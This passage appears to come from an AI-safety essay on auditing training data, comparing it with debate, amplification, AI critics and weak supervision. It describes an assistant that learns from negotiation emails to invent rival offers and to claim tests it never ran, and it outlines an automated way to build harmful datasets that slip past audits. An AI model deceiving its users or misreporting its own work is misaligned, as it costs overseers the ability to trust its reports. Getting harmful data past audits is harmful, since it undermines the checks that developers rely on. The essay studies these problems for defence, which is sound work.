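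The answers are too general for an audit. In the field for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic lists types of website and endings such as .com and .org. It describes the private datasets as covering "diverse domains and content types". The summary does not name the Anthropic models, not on the market, that generated some of the synthetic data, and an auditor worried about subliminal learning would need to know which they were. It mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning but does not describe the tasks, so an auditor could not recognise a block like the business training from it.

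Statistical tests can answer the narrower question of whether a developer trained on a particular text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) extends these tests from single passages to documents and whole collections. The auditor splits a document into passages and measures how easily the model predicts each one. A formula, fitted to texts already known to be in or out of the training data, converts these measurements into a score for each passage. The method then combines the scores so as to preserve a strong signal from a few passages, which an average over a long book would dilute.

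To interpret the result, the auditor scores, say, 99 similar documents that the developer is known not to have used. If the developer had not used the suspect document either, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99. For a collection, the auditor can compare all the scores at once, which may show that the developer used the collection even when no single document's score is convincing. The method can also produce a list of suspect documents while limiting the expected share that the developer did not use to, say, 10%.

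These guarantees require the unused documents to be comparable with the suspect ones, which is difficult to arrange. In one of Niu and colleagues' tests, the presumed training texts were 105 books published by 2021, and the unused ones were 60 books from 2023. A model that never saw the older books might still predict them more easily because websites quote them. Their test on scientific papers avoids this problem by using an open corpus from which the developers had set some papers aside.

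The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to each word of the text, which the operator of a closed model may not provide. To test for fine-tuning data, the auditor must also be able to query the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Research on open data could make a positive result from a test for training data more useful. If a laboratory had trained on the public examples that taught Tülu 3 to deny real inventions, an outsider could test for those examples and then ask the laboratory's model about inventions.

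Fuller access depends on the developer's consent. Andon Labs and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Opus 4.8, the institute before its release, but the card describes tests of the model's behaviour rather than inspections of its training data. Bodkin and colleagues describe a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets conditions for outside evaluators' access to models, data and documentation. Another proposal would give auditors months of access to a company's systems and let them interview its staff.

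## Where data auditing fits among the oversight methods

A developer can inspect its training data and its models' answers, but has limited time for either. Debate, amplification, AI critics and weaker supervisors help people judge the answers. A dataset audit instead requires people to judge what a model will learn from the data.

| | Debate | Amplification | AI critic | Weaker supervisor | Dataset audit |
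| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the overseer inspects | Arguments for and against an answer | Answers to smaller questions | An answer and a list of its possible faults | Answers that need a label | Documents, examples or preference pairs |
| When | During training and in use | While producing the answers that the next model learns from | During training and in use | Before the stronger model trains on the labels | Before training, or afterwards to trace a behaviour |
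| What the overseer must judge | The point in dispute | Each small question, and how the answers combine | Whether a reported fault is real | Most answers, without a consistent mistake | What a model will learn from the data |
| What it can catch | Errors that an opponent can find and demonstrate | Errors in a step that the overseer reads | Faults that a reviewer would overlook | Little directly, though the stronger model may not copy random errors | Dangerous facts, wrong labels, accidental patterns |
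| What it can miss | Flaws that neither debater can locate, and harm outside the question | Harm that appears only in the whole | Faults that the critic cannot recognise or does not report | Mistakes that the supervisor makes every time | Side effects with no visible sign, and habits learned from rewards |
| Work as the model improves | Longer debates, and an equally strong opponent | More levels of splitting | A stronger critic | A stronger supervisor, or worse labels | The same reading, but harder predictions |
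| Work as the data grows | One debate per answer judged | One tree per answer | One critique per answer | One label per answer | Constant for common faults, proportional for rare ones |

The last cell depends on whether the number of bad documents grows with the corpus. If 1% of documents are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the corpus contains a million documents or a billion. But if the number of bad documents is fixed, the auditor has to read ten times as much for the same chance when the corpus is ten times as large.

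### A negotiation dataset that reads well

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 negotiations with suppliers. In each example, the assistant receives a brief with the budget and past orders, then writes the buyer's emails. The emails are polite and get good prices, but in 300 examples the assistant mentions a cheaper offer from a rival supplier that isn't in the brief. After training, the assistant also becomes less honest in other work. When a user asks it to fix a program, it claims to have run tests it never ran. Anthropic reported a similar effect from the business training it used for Claude Opus 4.7.

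In a debate about the program, one model says that it tested the fix, and its opponent points out that the log contains no test. The judge can confirm this without understanding the program. Debate could therefore expose the false claim, but only after the assistant had learned to make it, and only if someone held a debate about that answer. It would not lead the judge back to the emails. If the company had used debate to judge the emails, the result would have depended on what the judge was asked. A judge deciding which email would get the lower price might favour one because it mentioned a rival offer, and the opponent would gain little by pointing out that the offer was invented.

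Under amplification, a person might split the task of writing an email into questions about the budget, the supplier's costs and the best argument for a discount. One copy of the model might falsely answer that a rival has offered $9,200. The person could discover the lie by asking where the figure came from, before the email became a training example. If nobody asks, distillation teaches the next model to write emails containing such lies directly. If the copies had already learned from the negotiation data, they might also claim to have checked things they hadn't when helping the person with other tasks.

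An AI critic given the brief could report the invented offer in any email it read, and given the log, it could report the false claim about testing. But it would assess these as separate faults in separate answers, so someone else would have to suspect that one caused the other. A critic made from the same model might also accept bluffing as normal business practice.

A weaker supervisor labeling the emails sees a courteous message and a good price, and approves. Because the supervisor makes this mistake every time, the stronger model can learn it as part of what makes an email good. The company would not find out until someone tested the model's honesty against correct answers.

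An auditor could find the invented offers before training. They appear in 3% of the examples, so a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the auditor would also have to compare the email with the brief, decide that a common bargaining tactic matters, and, hardest of all, predict that it will affect how the assistant reports on software. With only 10,000 examples, the company could avoid relying on that prediction by training a disposable copy of the model and testing its honesty in unrelated work.

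The faults would be harder to find if every sentence in the emails were true and the assistant only left out facts that weakened the buyer's position, such as a plan to order less next year. A critic would find no false statement, and an opponent in a debate could hardly object to ordinary discretion. An auditor who compared many emails with their briefs might notice that the omissions always favour the buyer, but would still have to guess whether the model would start leaving bad news out of its reports to its own user.

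If the company used reinforcement learning instead, the auditor would have no emails to read in advance, only the tasks and the scoring rule. That could make the audit easier. If the rule rewarded the size of the discount and ignored how the model obtained it, an auditor could read it in a minute and see that it would reward bluffing.

Once the auditor has found the bluffs, deleting all the negotiation data would also remove the bargaining skill it teaches. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) suggests a gentler option for borderline documents. A model compares documents in pairs, and the developer multiplies each document's chance of appearing in training by the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose emails with invented offers win 30% of their comparisons and the others win 60%. Each round then halves the bluffs' weight relative to the other emails, so after three rounds their share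 of the training examples falls from 3% to about 0.4%.

That might not be enough. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the examples made a model mostly abandon the charter it had learned, and nobody knows how small a share would be harmless here. Rewriting the 300 emails to use true arguments would probably be better, since it would keep most of what they teach about negotiating.

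### Whether auditing avoids the central difficulty

Scalable oversight is difficult because the overseer cannot judge what the system produces. Young argues that checking a model's training data is a well-posed problem by comparison, since libraries, publishers and content moderators already check large collections of text. Auditing the data before training also avoids a risk present in any test of a finished model, which is that the model may recognise the test or mislead the auditor.

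The volume of data weakens this argument. The public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If four tokens make about three words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 working years to read it all, so developers have to delegate the reading to programs. Anthropic lists classification among the methods it used to clean the data for Opus 4.8. The overseer then has to decide whether to trust how a program classified text that no person has read, which is a version of the original problem. Using an older model to read the data helps only if that model is trustworthy.

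Young's comparison with libraries and moderators also leaves out the harder part of auditing. A moderator decides whether a text is acceptable to publish, but an auditor has to predict what a model will do after training on it. The researchers whom Ye and colleagues tested were little better than chance at this. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but if a model predicts a side effect that people can't see any sign of in the data, they can't check the prediction by rereading the data.

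Someone who wanted to get a harmful dataset past an audit could also automate the work. In one of Ye and colleagues' methods, an AI model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and a program generates the datasets and trains a small model on each. The program keeps the descriptions whose datasets look ordinary, hide their side effect and still produce it. The AI model then makes small changes to these descriptions, and the cycle repeats. This and three other methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets, of which 6,575 still showed the target behaviour when a different AI judge assessed the trained models.

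However, a developer can test predictions about training by training a model, unlike answers that nobody can verify. An AI auditor that had correctly predicted the side effects of thousands of datasets would deserve some trust on the next one. Ye and colleagues released their collection partly to make such tests possible. Their datasets are small and synthetic, so a good record on them would be weaker evidence of how an auditor would perform on a pretraining corpus, which is far too expensive to test repeatedly. Even when a developer does train a model, testing it can only reveal behaviours that someone thinks to look for.

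Auditing therefore requires overseers to judge what a model will learn instead of whether an answer is good. This is an improvement for small datasets, where an experiment can show what the model learns. For a whole corpus, auditing mainly helps find content whose effects are easy to predict, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### Combining an audit with the other methods

An auditor can apply amplification to data by having models summarise a dataset in chunks and then summarise the summaries, as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent did. For the 10,000 negotiations, chunks of 50 would give 200 summaries, which models could condense into four. Each chunk would contain one or two invented offers on average. A model that summarised a chunk as "professional emails with a firm tone" would leave them out, and the models writing the later summaries could not recover them.

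A more specific question would work better, though someone has to think of it. If the models counted the offers in each chunk that have no source in the brief, the auditor could add up the counts, as in the ledger example, and get 300. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes a tool called Docent that could help once someone has an question in mind. It turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows it, and human experts can then correct the procedure. Docent works on model transcripts, but an auditor could write similar procedures for training examples.

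Debate could settle disputes about individual examples. Young points out that repeated filtering would reveal documents on which successive models disagree, such as one that the first model narrowly keeps and the next rejects. Young wants to study these documents to learn how training data changes a model's interpretation of written principles, but they would also suit debate. If two AI auditors disagreed about 2% of the negotiations, or 200 of them, a person who spent five minutes on each debate could judge them all in about 17 hours.

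Such a debate would work well for deciding whether the brief supports the rival offer, because either side could quote the brief. It would work less well for deciding whether the example will make a model dishonest, because neither debater could prove its case with a quotation, and the judge would have to make the kind of prediction that people already find difficult. Examples that both auditors wrongly approve would also never reach a debate.

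The other oversight methods also produce data that an auditor can check. Debate verdicts, critiques and a weaker supervisor's labels become training signals, and a consistent error in them is more dangerous than a random one. Each verdict may look reasonable alone, but if the longer argument wins 700 of 1,000 debates, an auditor has reason to suspect that the judge favours length. The auditor could then compare debates in which the honest side wrote less. The judge in Google DeepMind's debate training favoured length before the researchers limited the critiques. Goodfire similarly analyses preference data to find behaviours that the labels reward across many pairs.

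Checks on the model's output can also guide an audit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a version of OLMo 2 7B that learned, during preference training, to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining the model made the behaviour significantly less common. This is Goodfire's own result, and the behaviour has to be noticed before it can be traced. In the negotiation case, a critic could provide the starting point by catching the false claim about testing.

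An auditor can also use a suspicion to guide tests of the trained model. Schwettmann describes investigator agents, which are trained by reinforcement learning to find situations where a model shows a specified behaviour. An auditor who had found the invented offers could ask such an agent to look for false claims about completed work. Rare behaviours are hard to find this way, because an agent that almost never finds one gets almost no reward to learn from. Schwettmann's organisation, Transluce, uses a second model to give the agent a smoother reward signal.

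### When two checks fail together

Combining checks helps most when they miss different things. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the techniques always fail in the same cases, ten are no better than one.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. In their table, debate and weak-to-strong generalization share five of these:

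- an extreme or sudden increase in AI capability
- collusion between models
- emergent misalignment
- tasks that are about as hard to check as to do
- dangerous generalisation from training to new situations

Amplification does better, with only high cost and dangerous generalisation marked against it in the table. But they also warn that the models working on smaller questions might collude or deceive the overseer, and these risks are not marked against it. They treat amplification as unaffected by emergent misalignment only because they assume it involves no pretraining. They consider the most promising pair to be debate combined with representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly affects both methods.

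Their comparison does not cover dataset audits, but we can apply its list of risks to them. People who read human-written documents before training do not face collusion between models or a deceptive model, although these risks return if models write or read the data. Emergent misalignment is one of the problems an audit is supposed to prevent, but audits have had limited success so far. Dangerous generalisation affects an audit directly, because approving a dataset means predicting how a model will generalise from it. Six of the seven techniques in the comparison share this weakness, so an audit may add the least protection against dangerous generalisation.

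A list like this identifies conditions that could defeat several techniques, but it cannot show how often they would fail on the same case. That requires measurement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They started from an existing formula that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated:

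*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are each 90% accurate, *c*ₑ is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If both are right or both are wrong on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.5. A *k* of 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and a *k* of 1 means they are always wrong on the same questions. Goel and colleagues extended the formula to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

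They then compared 130 openly available models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, pairing each model only with models from other developers. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, so choosing an auditor from a different company may provide less independence than it seems to.

All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

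A weaker supervisor is also less useful when its mistakes resemble those of the model it supervises. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, training on the weaker model's labels raised the stronger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, and the gains were larger where the two models' mistakes differed more. Some of the improvement came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On questions that the supervisor got right and a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time.

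These are correlations, and the models are older than the ones developers now use. Goel and colleagues also tested exam questions rather than judgements about training data. But their starting formula can show what similar mistakes would do to two checks on a dataset. If each check misses a share *m* of the harmful datasets, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *k* · *m*(1 − *m*)

| Each check alone misses | Both miss, *k* = 0 | Both miss, *k* = 0.25 | Both miss, *k* = 0.5 | Both miss, *k* = 1 |
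| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.51% | 1% |

With a *k* of 0.5, two checks that each miss 20% of harmful datasets let through three times as many as independent checks would. If each check misses only 1%, they let through about 50 times as many. Correlation therefore matters more as the individual checks improve.

A less reliable check can also be a better addition than a more reliable one. If the first check misses 20%, adding a second that also misses 20%, with a *k* of 0.5, leaves 12% undetected. Adding an independent check that misses 40% leaves only 8%. This supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that researchers often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different cases. In both cases, a developer who rejects every dataset flagged by at least one check will also reject more harmless ones. Two independent checks that each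 have a 5% false alarm rate would together reject 9.75% of harmless datasets.

The AI auditors in the study by Ye and colleagues may have tended to miss the same behaviours. Three models from the GPT-5.6 family all missed the target behaviour in the same 20% of datasets. If their misses had been independent and equally common, each model would have had to miss the target in about 58% of datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 43% of the target behaviours in the human study, and three independent auditors with that miss rate would all fail only 8% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the human study used a sample of 64 datasets that may have been easier than the rest.

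The auditors could also have failed together because some datasets contain no readable clue. Another reader would not help then, however different its training, and the auditor would need another kind of evidence, such as word counts, the model's activations or the behaviour of a trained copy. In the negotiation case, two AI readers might both accept an invented offer as normal bargaining, but checking the trained copy's behaviour could reveal that it claims to have run tests it never ran.
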